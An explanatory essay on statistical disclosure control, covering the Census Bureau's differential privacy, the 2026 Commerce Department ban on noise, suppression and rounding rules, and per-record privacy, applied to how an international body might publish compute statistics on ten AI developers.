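Systematic errors can distort a district's figures more than random ones because they add up instead of cancelling out. The researchers found that the test data counted some people in the wrong areas, which made places look less mixed by race and party than they were. They suggested that this came from the Bureau's decision to aim for accuracy about the largest racial group in each area. The number of majority-minority districts changed in some of their simulations.

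Researchers also examined a method that lawyers use in voting rights cases, which estimates each voter's race from their surname and the racial makeup of their block. The noise did not make these estimates less accurate overall, but it changed many individual ones. In a reanalysis of a case about the school board of East Ramapo, New York, the noisy data lowered the estimated number of minority voters and produced fewer majority-minority districts.

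The Bureau responded to an early draft of this study and other comments by allowing more privacy loss and changing the adjustment step. It said the changes reduced total error for areas larger than the algorithm's own block groups but increased it for single blocks. It planned to publish test data with the final settings several weeks after the 2020 counts came out, so the researchers could not check the final system before many states began drawing maps.

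### Was swapping more accurate?

The published 2010 counts are a good benchmark for total population because the Bureau's record swapping left each block's total and voting-age population unchanged. They are a worse benchmark for race because swapping had already altered those figures. The 2021 findings on race therefore measured the difference between two distorted datasets and could not show which was closer to the truth.

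Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, avoided this problem by using the noisy counts that TopDown produces before it adjusts them. The Bureau had at first refused to release these counts, but published a set based on the 2010 census in April 2023.

Suppose a block has 40 Black residents, a number outsiders do not know. The noisy count is 47, and TopDown publishes 42. The published count minus the noisy count is −5, which is the algorithm's error (+2) minus the noise (+7). Outsiders cannot separate the two for a single block. But the noise averages zero, so averaging the difference over thousands of blocks cancels the noise and leaves the algorithm's average error, or bias.

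Researchers can measure the error from swapping in a similar way. Swapping's errors are independent of the noise, so the average squared difference between the swapped and noisy counts equals swapping's average squared error plus the variance of the noise. The Bureau has published that variance, so anyone can subtract it to get swapping's average squared error. To gauge the uncertainty in their estimates of TopDown's bias, the researchers also used a separate run of the algorithm on the same census, because the errors in that run were unrelated to the noise in the first.

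They found that both methods were nearly unbiased on average for total population and racial groups, and had errors of roughly similar size. Both were less accurate for Hispanic and multiracial residents. The noisy counts were too inaccurate to use directly, and the adjustment that critics blamed for bias made them usable.

For total population, the average is close to zero partly because TopDown keeps each state's total exact. Every person it removes from one place appears in another, so it could shift many people out of mixed areas without changing the average. Kenny and colleagues also report averages close to zero in areas with different levels of racial diversity, which is better evidence that the final system did not repeat the problem they found in 2021. They still warn that an average can hide bias in particular places.

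Errors of the same size can also point in different directions. *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) built a version of swapping, the old method, from Bureau publications, court documents and conversations with employees, because the Bureau has never released its own version. It found that swapping and TopDown could bias the same statistic in opposite directions, so a researcher comparing the 2010 and 2020 censuses might mistake a change of method for a change in the population.

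For three censuses, users could not measure how swapping affected the statistics. They could examine TopDown closely because the Bureau published its code and settings, which probably made the new errors seem more alarming than the old ones. A monitoring body would publish only a few figures, so with little extra work it could print each noisy result beside the adjusted version from the start, without the long wait that census researchers had.

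### Small places and small groups

*Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* explains that the Bureau adds the same amount of noise to a given table at a given geographic level whether the count is large or small. The average error in a county's total population was 1.8 people, which is negligible in a county of a million and about 1% in a county of 200. But the 2010 census divided more than 300 million people among 11.1 million blocks, about 28 per block, so the average block error of 4.9 people is about 18% of an average block's population.

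Counts of minority residents in small counties can have large errors even when the county's total is nearly right. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* reports a comparison of death rates calculated with the old method's population counts and with differentially private ones, made while the old method was still in use. In McCulloch County, Texas, the rate for Black residents was 24% lower with the old method's counts. The number of deaths was the same, so the new method must have counted roughly 24% fewer Black residents. In Clarke County, Virginia, it counted roughly 21% more Hispanic residents. The rates for White residents changed by 0.3% or less in both counties. A health official using the new counts could have seen a racial gap in mortality that was only a result of the noise, or missed a real one.

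These two counties are extreme examples, and the Bureau later allowed much more privacy loss than in its early tests. Still, the pattern follows from adding similar noise to groups of very different sizes.

The Bureau used most of the states' share of rho to make the figures for tribal areas more accurate. It could have used the same privacy loss to improve the figures for rural towns or city blocks instead, so someone had to decide whose statistics mattered more.

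The noise also has to be compared with the errors a census already makes when it misses people or guesses the missing answers on incomplete forms. Kenny and colleagues found that noise and swapping generally caused errors no larger than these, except in places with few people. *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy* (2022), by Ryan Steed and colleagues, found that existing errors in census data misdirected far more education funding than differential privacy would, and that this particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups.

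Independent errors combine by their squares, so a small error adds little to a large one. If a district's count of poor children is typically off by 100, adding noise of typical size 30 raises the typical error to √(100² + 30²), or about 104. If the count were typically off by only 30 and the noise were 100, the noise would account for nearly all the error.

### Do research findings survive?

Steed, Eduardo Schnadower Mustri and Alessandro Acquisti have since tested whether 303 findings from 93 published social science studies would hold under differential privacy. Their paper appeared in PNAS in October 2026, and MIT Sloan, Acquisti's business school, calls the study the largest of its kind. About 91% of the findings held under commonly used settings and 77% under much stronger protection, according to the school's article *New research finds privacy protections preserve most social science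 findings*. The distortions were generally smaller than the differences that appear when other researchers repeat a study.

This is good news for researchers who study large populations, but it doesn't address the mapmakers' complaint. A study's conclusion, such as that income rises with education, can still hold when every average behind it is slightly wrong. But a mapmaker or a county health official needs the number itself to be accurate. Published studies also tend to use enough data for their findings to stand out from random variation, so testing noise on them may understate its effect on other research.

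### The lawsuits

Alabama sued the Bureau in March 2021, before the redistricting data came out. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) recounts that the state asked the court to block the new system, arguing that the noise would make it harder to draw districts that protect minority voters. The case failed to stop the release. MTPR reports that it was eventually dropped, while Talking Points Memo, a news site, describes it as a loss for the state. States across the country drew their districts from the noisy data.

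America First Legal, a group co-founded by President Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued in 2025 to force the Bureau to issue new 2020 results. Three judges ruled that the group had missed the deadline. The group refiled the case, and in June 2026 it was still challenging another statistical technique from the 2020 census, according to MTPR.

Neither lawsuit led to a ruling that the noise was too large or that the Bureau had chosen the wrong balance, and the executive branch settled the question instead.

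### The ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce signed Department Administrative Order 216-26, which applies to statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) divides protection methods into three groups. Coarsening, now the preferred method, means publishing less detail, for example by rounding, merging groups or giving ranges. Suppression means withholding figures, which the agencies may do only as a last resort, when the law forbids coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness. The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to entries in a dataset, and bans the agencies from using it for any statistical product.

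The Census Bureau reads this definition broadly. Its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, last revised in August 2026, defines noise infusion to include record swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy. The Bureau therefore can't return to its 2010 methods, which some people had wanted. The order also leaves the confidentiality laws in force, so the Bureau must still hide individual answers but has fewer ways to do it.

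The effects vary by product, because the Bureau already protected many of its statistics without noise:

| Product | The Bureau's plans in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | Release test data for public comment in mid-2027 |
| American Community Survey | Change methods gradually and finish by 2029 |
| Other household surveys | Assess the risks and look for new methods |
| Most economic indicators | Little change, since they already use suppression |
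| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| County Business Patterns | Look for alternatives to noise |
| Job statistics based on state unemployment insurance records | Keep noise where agreements with states require it, until the agreements change |

The ban covers only new products, so the 2020 census tables stay as they are. Outside researchers who use the Bureau's confidential data may still protect their results with noise. The Bureau's own employees may do the same in journal articles and working papers if they add a disclaimer that the views are their own.

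### Can coarsening replace noise?

Cynthia Dwork and six other researchers attacked the order in a guest post, *An American privacy emergency* (2026). They have a stake in the method because Dwork and Adam Smith helped invent differential privacy and John Abowd led its adoption at the Bureau. But anyone can check their main example, which concerns business statistics that cover very few firms.

A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau never publishes a figure for a single firm. Instead it publishes the combined number of workers for each pair of firms in the same town, for the two breweries, and for the two companies that happen to be publicly owned, which are North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler. Suppose the totals are:

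- 40 for North Bend
- 35 for South Bend
- 50 for the two breweries
- 45 for the two publicly owned companies.

Each total covers two firms, but together the totals reveal the number of workers at all four. Adding the last two totals counts North Bend's brewery twice and each of South Bend's firms once. Subtracting South Bend's 35 workers leaves 60, so North Bend's brewery has 30. Subtraction then gives 10 workers at North Bend's bottler, 20 at South Bend's brewery and 15 at its bottler.

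The example uses only grouping, but the order also allows rounding. If the Bureau rounded every total to the nearest 10, each could be off by up to 5, and the same calculation would give the brewery's workforce to within 7.5. That improves protection, though a rival might not need a more precise estimate. Noise gives a similar uncertainty, and with differential privacy the agency can also calculate how much protection remains after many releases. Privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines makes the general point in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026) that banning a tool doesn't remove the trade-off between accuracy and privacy.

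Abowd told NPR that coarsening would drastically reduce the detail in the 2030 redistricting data, and that most mapmakers would probably find the data unusable. Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University said that the Bureau might be unable to publish data for counties with only a couple of hundred people. A change meant to improve accuracy could therefore remove some statistics for these counties, whose total populations would have had an error of about two people under the 2020 settings.

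Bureau officials have accepted part of this criticism. At a statistics conference in August 2026, they confirmed that the Bureau would stop publishing entire datasets, according to attendees' notes described in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. One official said that small groups had always been the hardest to protect and had suffered most from the protection methods.

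### Does noise undermine trust?

The department's case concerns trust as well as accuracy. Its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that the indiscriminate use of noise, even where no law required it, had undermined confidence in the department's statistics. She did not respond when the reporter asked for examples.

A better argument for the department's position is that readers who see "fewer than 20" know the publisher has held something back, but they will take "17" as a count. Simon Kissane, who commented on Dwork's post, gave an example from Kiryas Joel, a largely Hasidic Jewish village in New York. The 2020 tables show 17 Native Americans and 12 Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders there. Kissane doubted the 17 but could not tell whether it came from noise, mistakes on the forms or real residents, and knowing the average size of the noise does not answer that question for any single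 figure.

However, the most widely shared attack on the noise concerned state population totals, which were published without noise. In October 2025, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote that a "shady 'privacy' formula" had scrambled the census and helped hand Democrats extra seats in Congress. Talking Points Memo reports that the post reached 8.5 million views. Misty Heggeness, a former economist at the Bureau, said that the method's complexity made it an easy target for people who wanted to sow distrust.

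Steven Ruggles, one of the system's leading critics before 2020, now rejects these claims. He told Talking Points Memo that after years of tests he was satisfied that the final noise was too small to compromise the data, and that it was very unlikely to affect a majority-minority district. His change of mind suggests open testing can persuade an initially hostile expert, but it evidently did not persuade the public figures who repeated the accusation.

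Confidentiality supports trust too. Dwork and her co-authors warn that people and businesses will stop answering surveys if they expect their answers to leak. Neither they nor Eichamer offered measurements of how noise, or its absence, affects public confidence or response rates. Jarosz objected that the department issued the ban with little explanation and without the usual public comment. Dwork and her co-authors call the order politically motivated, which Bureau officials deny.

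### The American Community Survey in late 2026

The first visible effect of the order was a delay to the American Community Survey, which asks households each year about matters such as income, commuting and education. Governments use the results to plan services and distribute money. The Bureau normally publishes the first results in September, but in August 2026 it announced that it would postpone the 2025 figures while it adapted to the order. It released them at the end of October, about six weeks late.

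The remaining releases would normally have started in December, but in November the Bureau's calendar listed their date as "TBD", according to Talking Points Memo. More than 100 organisations had already complained to the Secretary of Commerce. The survey's longtime head, Donna Daily, left on November 13, and accounts differ on whether a clash over the order was the reason. The Bureau had also lost an estimated 15% of its staff by the end of 2025, so the ban may not be the only cause of the delay.

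Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Bureau and signed Dwork's post, expects the survey to need very aggressive coarsening and suppression because it asks so many questions. Each answer makes a household easier to single out. A monitoring body that published several characteristics of each developer would face the same problem, since a table by country, chip type and size of training run could easily single out one of ten developers.

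### What ten developers have in common with a small town

Every table from a monitoring body would describe a small group. The census could make figures for tribal areas more accurate by allocating them privacy loss that would otherwise have gone to other places. A monitoring body with ten contributors could similarly favour some statistics over others, such as the count of incidents over total training compute, but it would have no large population whose figures stayed accurate however it divided the privacy loss.

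An international monitoring body would also have to decide how much accuracy to give up, because the mathematics does not determine this. Under the same confidentiality law, one group of American officials allowed a total privacy-loss budget (rho) of 2.63 and another banned noise. The international body could face a similar reversal whenever its leadership changed, unless its members set the rules in advance.

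A treaty that based a duty on a published figure would have the same problem as congressional districts. Suppose members had to slow their training once the world's total passed 120 units. A noisy total could cross that threshold by chance, so the body would have to apply the rule to its exact records and keep the published figure for information only.

The monitoring body could not use two of the best defences of the census noise. The first is that the noise was small compared with the errors already in the data. If each of the ten developers misreported its compute by about 5%, independently of the others, their total of 100 would be off by about 2, but with a cap of 50 and an epsilon of 1, the noise would average 50 in size. The second is that most research conclusions survive the noise. Steed and colleagues tested findings from social science, where studies usually draw on many people.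 Readers of the monitoring body's statistics would most want to know whether compute is growing, and at the same epsilon the noise could hide even a doubling.

The body could not rely on swapping either. Exchanging records between regions hides where someone lives but leaves the overall total exact, so a developer could still subtract its own figure from the world total. Writing about cybersecurity management in *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy*, Clark, Garfinkel and claffy reach a similar view of company data. They argue that differential privacy is poorly suited to protecting companies' secrets in industry-wide statistics, and propose adding noise based on a practical assessment of the harm that disclosure would cause.

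## How do statistical agencies and treaty bodies usually protect data on a few large actors?

Statistical agencies published totals dominated by a few large companies long before differential privacy existed. They usually test each total against a simple rule and withhold those that fail. Six European statistical offices updated a shared manual of such methods, the Center of Excellence on SDC's *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025). Treaty organisations mostly rely instead on the consent of the states concerned.

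### Testing whether a total is safe

The simplest rule is to publish a total only if it has a minimum number of contributors, normally three. With only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. A guide to protecting business tables, sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, advises against much higher minimums. If 99 of the 100 companies in a total publish their accounts, anyone can work out the hundredth company's figure, but preventing this with a minimum of 101 would rule out almost every table.

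A minimum count also ignores the size of each contributor. In one of the guide's examples, a region has 51 mining companies and the largest has 99% of the turnover, so the total is nearly that company's own figure. Dominance rules are meant to catch such cases by treating a total as unsafe if the n largest contributors account for more than k% of it.

Some agencies withhold a total only if the largest contributor's share exceeds a limit such as 90%. Suppose a region's total of 46 comes from three of the ten developers, which used 40, 5 and 1. The largest accounts for 87%, so the agency can publish the total. But the developer that used 5 can subtract its own figure from the total and learn that the largest used at most 41, which is only 2.5% above the true figure.

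The p% rule tests for this kind of subtraction. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the total is unsafe when

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁.

The left side is the combined contribution of everyone except the two largest contributors. It is also the error the second-largest contributor makes if it subtracts its own figure from the total and treats the rest as the largest contributor's. No other single contributor can estimate a rival's figure more closely by subtraction.

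With p set at 15, the ten-developer total passes because 40 remains after subtracting the two largest contributions, and the minimum is 6, which is 15% of the largest contribution (also 40). The developer that used 20 learns only that the largest used at most 80. The regional total fails because only 1 remains after the same subtraction.

Agencies count all the branches of one company as a single contributor. A monitoring body might have to count a state the same way if it sees all its own developers' returns. The United States has 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 and China has about 10%. The remaining 18% is above the limit of 10.8%, so a world total would pass. By subtracting its own share from that total, China's government could conclude only that the American share was at most 90%.

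### Why differential privacy gives a different verdict

The ten-developer total passes the p% rule but fails differential privacy, as any exact total does, mainly because the two tests assume different attackers. As the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) applies it, the p% rule assumes that before publication a company can estimate each rival's figure only to within 100% (Bockrath and Yorgason 2026, *Noise Infusion at BEA*). Differential privacy allows for an attacker who already knows the other nine figures and could subtract their sum, 60, from the total to get the tenth developer's exact figure, 40.

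An extension of the p% rule covers cases where the second-largest contributor can estimate the combined figure of the smaller ones to within q%. The limit then becomes (p/q) × x₁. In the earlier example, the developer with 20 knew the eight smaller developers' total to within 10%, so q is 10. The limit rises to 60, and the world total fails the rule.

| Test | World total of 100 | Regional total of 46 |
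|---|---|---|
| At least 3 contributors | Pass | Pass |
| Largest has at most 90% | Pass | Pass |
| Two largest have at most 87% | Pass | Fail |
| p% rule, p = 15 | Pass | Fail |
| p% rule, p = 15, smaller developers known to within 10% | Fail | Fail |
| Differential privacy, exact figure | Fail | Fail |

Rivals could also pool their figures. If the six developers with figures from 20 down to 4 did so, they would learn that the largest developer used at most 45, only 12.5% above the true figure. No five developers could get a ceiling within 15%. A publisher that relies on the p% rule therefore has to guess who might cooperate, which is hard for companies and even harder for allied governments.

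The rule also has no equivalent of composition, which tracks how much several releases reveal together. In the earlier example of a late filer, the totals of 92 and 100 both pass the rule, but subtracting one from the other reveals the late filer's value of 8.

Agencies keep the value of p secret because anyone who knew it could learn something about a figure from the decision to withhold it. If p were known to be 15, readers could infer from a withheld regional total that the developers below the top two together used less than 15% of what the largest did. A monitoring body using the p% rule would therefore have to ask its members to trust a limit that most of them could not see, whereas a publisher using differential privacy can announce epsilon without weakening the guarantee.

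### Withheld figures and how to recover them

Withholding one unsafe figure is seldom enough. Suppose the ten developers are in three regions:

| Region | Developers | Total | p% rule, p = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 5, 1 | 46 | Unsafe |
| B | 20, 4, 2, 2 | 28 | Safe |
| C | 12, 8, 6 | 26 | Safe |

If the body withholds only Region A's figure, readers can subtract 28 and 26 from the world total of 100 and recover the missing 46. The body must therefore withhold a second figure that would be safe to publish on its own, a step called secondary suppression. If it withholds Region B's figure, readers can work out only that A and B used 74 together, which passes the p% rule, but the body has then withheld two of the three regional figures to protect one developer.

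Agencies have to withhold more figures when a table has more dimensions. In an example from Bockrath and Yorgason, one unsafe figure in a table of four rows and three columns leads the agency to withhold three others, so a third of the table is missing. They describe choosing which extra figures to withhold as resource-intensive and prone to error.

Readers can still narrow down the missing figures. In an example from sdcTools, four figures are missing from two rows and two columns. Based on the published totals, the missing figures add up to 7 and 3 across the rows, and to 6 and 4 down the columns. The top-left figure must be between 3 and 6, because it adds up to 6 with the figure below it, which can be at most 3. If any of the four figures belongs to a single company, that company can work out the other three exactly. A table of ten developers by region and chip type would have many figures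 that each belong to a single developer.

A second publisher can completely undo the protection even if the body follows its own rule correctly, and the body can do nothing about it. If a member state that hosts all of Region B's developers announces their total of 28, anyone can subtract it from 74 to get 46 for the remaining developers. The developer with 5 can then subtract its own figure and again work out that the largest used at most 41.

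The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method to withhold about 60% of some 3.6 million figures in its Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, according to Webb and colleagues. Even so, the method is designed to stop only attackers who have no outside data and use only addition, subtraction and multiplication by constants. The Bureau also can't publish new statistics from the same records, because it can't tell which withheld figures a new kind of table might expose.

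Gaps especially damage trend data, because a figure that is safe to publish one year may be unsafe the next. Bockrath and Yorgason consider a figure with a 70% chance of appearing in each edition. If the chances were independent, a five-year series would have only a 17% chance of being complete. Readers of an AI monitoring body's statistics would mostly want to follow growth, so a missing year could matter more to them than a moderate error in every year.

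### Random multipliers

Evans, Zayatz and Slanta (1998), in *Using Noise for Disclosure Limitation of Establishment Tabular Data*, proposed a method, now called EZS noise, that avoids gaps in the tables. The agency multiplies each company's figure by a random factor before it makes any tables. For example, it might draw a percentage between 3% and 15%, then toss a coin to decide whether to raise or lower the figure by that amount. A company that reported 500 and drew −8% would enter every table as 460. The tables add up because they all use the same altered figures.

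If every size between 3% and 15% is equally likely, the typical error in the ten-developer total is about 4.6, and it cannot exceed 15. Laplace noise with a cap of 50 and an epsilon of 1 has an average size of 50. EZS noise is smaller because it hides only part of each developer's figure rather than all of it.

The errors partly cancel when a total has many similar contributors, but not when a single company dominates it. In simulations with these factors, Bockrath and Yorgason found an average error of 2.2% for twelve equal contributors and 8.6% for two contributors, one of which was 23 times as large as the other. They see this as an advantage, since totals dominated by one contributor need the most protection. But a monitoring body's readers would often care most about those totals.

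The Bureau of Labor Statistics has tested the method for its employment census. Webb and colleagues report that *An Evaluation Of BLS Noise Research for the Quarterly Census of Employment* (Yang, Pramanik and colleagues) found too little protection for small figures and large distortions in large totals. Much of the first problem arises because the errors are percentages. For an ice-cream shop with three employees, a 10% error gives a range of 2.7 to 3.3, so the true number is still obvious. For a very large employer, 10% is thousands of jobs, often more than the employer would want hidden.

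EZS noise has no guarantee like that of differential privacy. Seeman and colleagues point out that both it and the p% rule can reveal facts about large contributors with certainty. Suppose the largest developer's figure of 40 enters the tables as 36.8. A rival who isolates that number, and knows that the factors never change a figure by more than 15%, can be sure that the true figure is between 32 and 43. Repeated publication can reveal more. If the developer keeps the same factor and doubles its compute, its altered figure also doubles, which reveals its exact growth rate. If it gets a new factor each year, the errors in a figure that changes little will average out.

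The BEA planned to start using EZS noise in its official statistics on June 10, 2026, but the Commerce Department had banned noise six days earlier.

### What treaty bodies publish

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in most of the world's countries and publishes little about any one of them. Its standard safeguards agreement allows it to publish only summaries of what it learns, and only if its Board of Governors decides to and the states directly concerned agree. The IAEA's annual report gives the amount of nuclear material by type of agreement, not by state. One type covers only India, Israel and Pakistan. Three states would just satisfy a rule requiring at least three contributors to each published total, but if one of them had very little material, each of the other two could subtract its own amount from the total and get a good estimate of the other's.

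States can also agree to publish coarse figures about themselves. Under guidelines from 1997, nine states committed to declaring their civilian plutonium each year through the IAEA, rounded to the nearest 100 kilograms, or 1,000 kilograms for plutonium in spent fuel. Rounding to 100 kilograms can hide up to 50 kilograms, about six times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for one nuclear weapon. For Britain, which has declared more than 100 tonnes, the same error is negligible.

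The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a confidentiality annex to its treaty that lets a state mark the information it supplies as confidential. The OPCW may release general information on how the treaty is working if its governing bodies approve, and it may release any other information if the state it concerns expressly consents. Its reports have named seven of the eight states that declared chemical weapons stockpiles and called the eighth, which outsiders widely identify as South Korea, only "a State Party". The OPCW has also published the combined size of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, so anyone who could find the other seven states' figures could subtract them to get the eighth's.

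The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) shares much more. It sends recordings from its worldwide network of seismic and other sensors to all its member states, and researchers can apply for access under a contract. But these recordings describe the Earth and its atmosphere, not confidential information reported by companies, so the CTBTO's openness is a poor guide to what AI developers would accept.

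Consent could also help a monitoring body, and the p% rule can account for it. If the largest developer in Region A agrees to publication, the developer with 5 becomes the largest that still needs protection. The limit falls to 15% of 5, or 0.75, and the remaining 1 exceeds it, so the total of 46 passes. Agencies that publish European foreign trade statistics go further and protect only the companies that ask for it, because the standard rules would remove a very large part of the tables, according to sdcTools. But most AI developers would probably ask, and under a consent rule the largest developer could block the figures that readers most want.

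### Rounding, grouping and delay for ten developers

Rounding is much more accurate than the Laplace noise a total would need. If the body rounds its world total to the nearest 10, the error is at most 5, so a published 100 means a true total between 95 and 105. The developer with 20, which knows the eight smaller developers' total to within 10%, can then place the largest only between 31 and 49. If the body published the exact total, that developer could place the largest between 36 and 44.

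How well rounding protects a developer depends partly on luck. The regional total of 46 rounds to 50, so the true total could be as high as 55, and the developer with 5 can conclude only that the largest used at most 50, which is 25% above the true figure of 40. If the largest had used 48, the total of 54 would also round to 50, and the same ceiling of 50 would be only 4% too high.

Other published figures can narrow the range. Suppose the body publishes the exact world total of 100, which passed the p% rule, and rounds the totals for Regions A, B and C to 50, 30 and 30. Regions B and C must each have used at least 25, so Region A used at most 50, which narrows its range from 45–55 to 45–50. The developer that used 5 can then work out that the largest developer used at most 45. That is within 15% of the true figure, so the published figures together fail the body's standard, although each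 looked safe alone.

Overlapping ranges from different publishers have the same weakness. If a member state announced that Region A's total was between 40 and 48, readers could combine this with the body's range of 45 to 55 and learn that the total was between 45 and 48. The body would have to check every new range against everything that it and its members had already published, and it still could not account for what they might publish later.

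Wider ranges would be safer but less informative. To hide whether the largest developer was in the data, a range would have to include the totals both with it (100) and without it (60). A range of 50 to 150 would do this, but the total could then double from 70 to 140 without changing the published range.

Grouping has a similar drawback. Combining Regions A and B gives a safe total of 74, but readers could already calculate that figure when the body withheld both. Grouping developers by size can also expose the largest one. A table that showed one developer above 30, two between 10 and 30 and seven below 10 would contain no names, but most readers would know which developer was above 30. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, has combined rounding with a minimum threshold for census tables. With a minimum count of 10, the body could publish a count of developers only if it included all ten.

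Ratios are usually easier to protect than totals, because readers cannot add and subtract them in the same way. But if readers know there are ten developers, they can calculate from an average of 10 that the total is 100. An index of growth would reveal less, provided that every year's total stayed secret, because readers could use any one total and the index to calculate the rest.

Delaying publication would quickly make the figures less useful to competitors. If the world's AI computation grows about fourfold a year, as Kumar and Manning project, a two-year-old total would be about a sixteenth of the current one. But that old total would also be of little use to a government that wanted to know whether development was speeding up now. Rivals could still use old exact figures to correct their methods of estimating new ones. A two-year delay also would not protect a state whose secret project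 was still running when the figures came out.

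## Can larger actors be given weaker protection?

Ordinary differential privacy gives every contributor the same guarantee, so the noise on a total must be large enough to hide the largest contributor. In the ten-developer example, half as much noise would be enough to hide any of the other nine. Seeman and colleagues proposed per-record differential privacy for this kind of data. It lets the publisher add less noise, but contributors with larger figures get weaker protection.

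### A public rule with secret results

Ordinary zCDP sets the same maximum privacy loss, rho, for every record. In the per-record version, the publisher announces a policy function, P, and any possible record r has a loss of at most P(r). For example, a monitoring body could announce a maximum loss of 0.5 for developers that used up to 5 units of compute and 2 for those that used between 5 and 10. Each developer could then look up its own maximum loss.

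The body would have to keep each developer's actual loss secret. If the rule gave a loss of 32 to any developer that used between 35 and 40 units of compute, announcing that the largest developer's loss was 32 would reveal that its compute was in that range. An older method, personalised differential privacy, makes each contributor's loss public, so the loss cannot depend on confidential figures.

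### Unit splitting

To apply the idea to a total, Seeman and colleagues use unit splitting. The publisher sets a threshold T and cuts each record into the smallest number of pieces, k, that are no larger than T. It then adds up the pieces and adds enough Gaussian noise to protect one piece at the chosen rho. A record cut into k pieces has a loss of

P(r) = ρ × k².

Suppose the monitoring body sets a threshold of 5 and a rho of 0.5. The noise then has a standard deviation of 5, so the total of 100 has a 95% range of about plus or minus 10. The developer with 12 is split into pieces of 5, 5 and 2. The last column of the table shows how often an observer who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm could detect that a developer was in the data.

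| Developer's compute | Pieces | Privacy loss (rho) | Detected at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 32 | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 99% |
| 12 | 3 | 4.5 | 91% |
| 8 or 6 | 2 | 2 | 64% |
| 5 or less | 1 | 0.5 | 26% |

A published figure near 100 makes the largest developer's presence obvious, because the true total without it would be 60, which is eight standard deviations lower. The smallest developer is safer than the table suggests, because it adds only 1 to the total and the noise could hide a contribution of 5. Its actual privacy loss, which Seeman and colleagues call the realised loss, is 0.02.

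The loss grows with the square of k because removing the largest developer shifts the total eight times as far as removing one full piece, and rho is proportional to the square of that shift. With Laplace noise, epsilon would grow only in proportion to k, as it does for any group of k records.

Splitting does not change the total, so the body would publish the same figure if it added noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the exact 100. It could also describe the figure's privacy protection in the ordinary way, with a cap of 40 and a rho of 32 for every developer. Smaller developers get a much stronger guarantee under the per-record description, but the largest developer faces the same trade-off between privacy and accuracy as before. A threshold of 20 would reduce its privacy loss to 2 but widen the 95% range to plus or minus 39.

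Unit splitting removes the need for a cap, so the total can show growth at the frontier. If the largest developer doubled its compute to 80, the true total would rise to 140 and the noise would stay the same, but the developer's privacy loss would rise from 32 to 128. If all ten developers used four times as much compute, roughly the yearly growth that Kumar and Manning project for the world's AI computation, the loss would be 16 times as large for every developer that had filled its pieces. The body would therefore need a rule for raising the threshold each year, based on public estimates rather than its own files.

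Counts and medians don't need splitting, because one large record cannot change them much more than a small one can. The publisher can calculate them first, at the same loss for everyone. For example, if it used a rho of 0.5 to publish the number of developers with an incident, the largest developer's total loss would rise only from 32 to 32.5.

States would be less well protected than the table suggests. If one state hosted the five smallest developers, each developer would have a loss of at most 0.5, but the policy would allow a loss of 12.5 for the group. This is because five pieces together have 25 times the loss of one. A company also could not protect itself by reporting as two subsidiaries with 20 units each. Each subsidiary would have a loss of 8, but the company would still have a loss of 32.

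### Tests on cattle and businesses

Seeman and colleagues tested unit splitting on three datasets. On simulated heavy-tailed data, with rho at 1, half of the published totals were within 10% of the truth, and fewer than 1% of records had a loss above 1. They also used the US Department of Agriculture's cattle inventory survey to publish totals for states and their agricultural districts. They treated each county as one record because data on single farms were not available. Lower thresholds made the totals much more accurate, and most counties kept the smallest possible loss.

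The third dataset was the synthetic version of *County Business Patterns*, again limited to groups of at least 100 establishments. Unit splitting produced far smaller errors than ordinary caps had, even for narrowly defined industries. The tested thresholds of 100, 5 and 2 employees left about 97%, 66% and 47% of establishments whole. An employer with 1,000 workers has 100 times the privacy loss of a small shop at a threshold of 100, and 40,000 times at a threshold of 5.

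Most establishments had a realised privacy loss well below the policy's limit, but this gap narrowed as the thresholds fell. The method is appealing because only a small minority of records lose much privacy. In the ten-developer example, however, five developers have a loss above the minimum, and they account for 86% of the compute.

### Making the loss grow more slowly

If privacy loss grows with the square of a record's size, the guarantee quickly becomes meaningless for very large records. In an example from *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (Finley, Caruso and colleagues, 2024), the threshold is 10 employees, and a company with 10,000 employees has a million times the loss of a company with 10 or fewer. The paper develops two kinds of mechanism whose loss grows more slowly with size.

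The first kind transforms the total before adding noise. For example, the publisher takes the square root of the total, adds Gaussian noise, squares the result and corrects it so that it is right on average. A large contribution changes the square root less than it changes the total, so the loss grows in proportion to a record's size instead of its square. A fourth root or a logarithm slows the growth further.

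The second kind adds fat-tailed noise, which is usually small but occasionally very large. One version draws noise z with a probability density proportional to exp(−√(|z|/s)), where s sets the scale. For a record of size x, epsilon is √(x/s), so a record four times as large has only twice the epsilon. Epsilon grows slowly because the tails fall slowly, so the distributions of results with and without the record overlap considerably even when the record shifts the total by a large amount.

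The table applies these four methods to the ten developers. With each method, the total of 100 has a standard deviation of 5. The losses are upper limits, expressed in terms of rho.

| Method | Developer with 40 | Developer with 20 | Developer with 5 | Developer with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Laplace noise | 11.3 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
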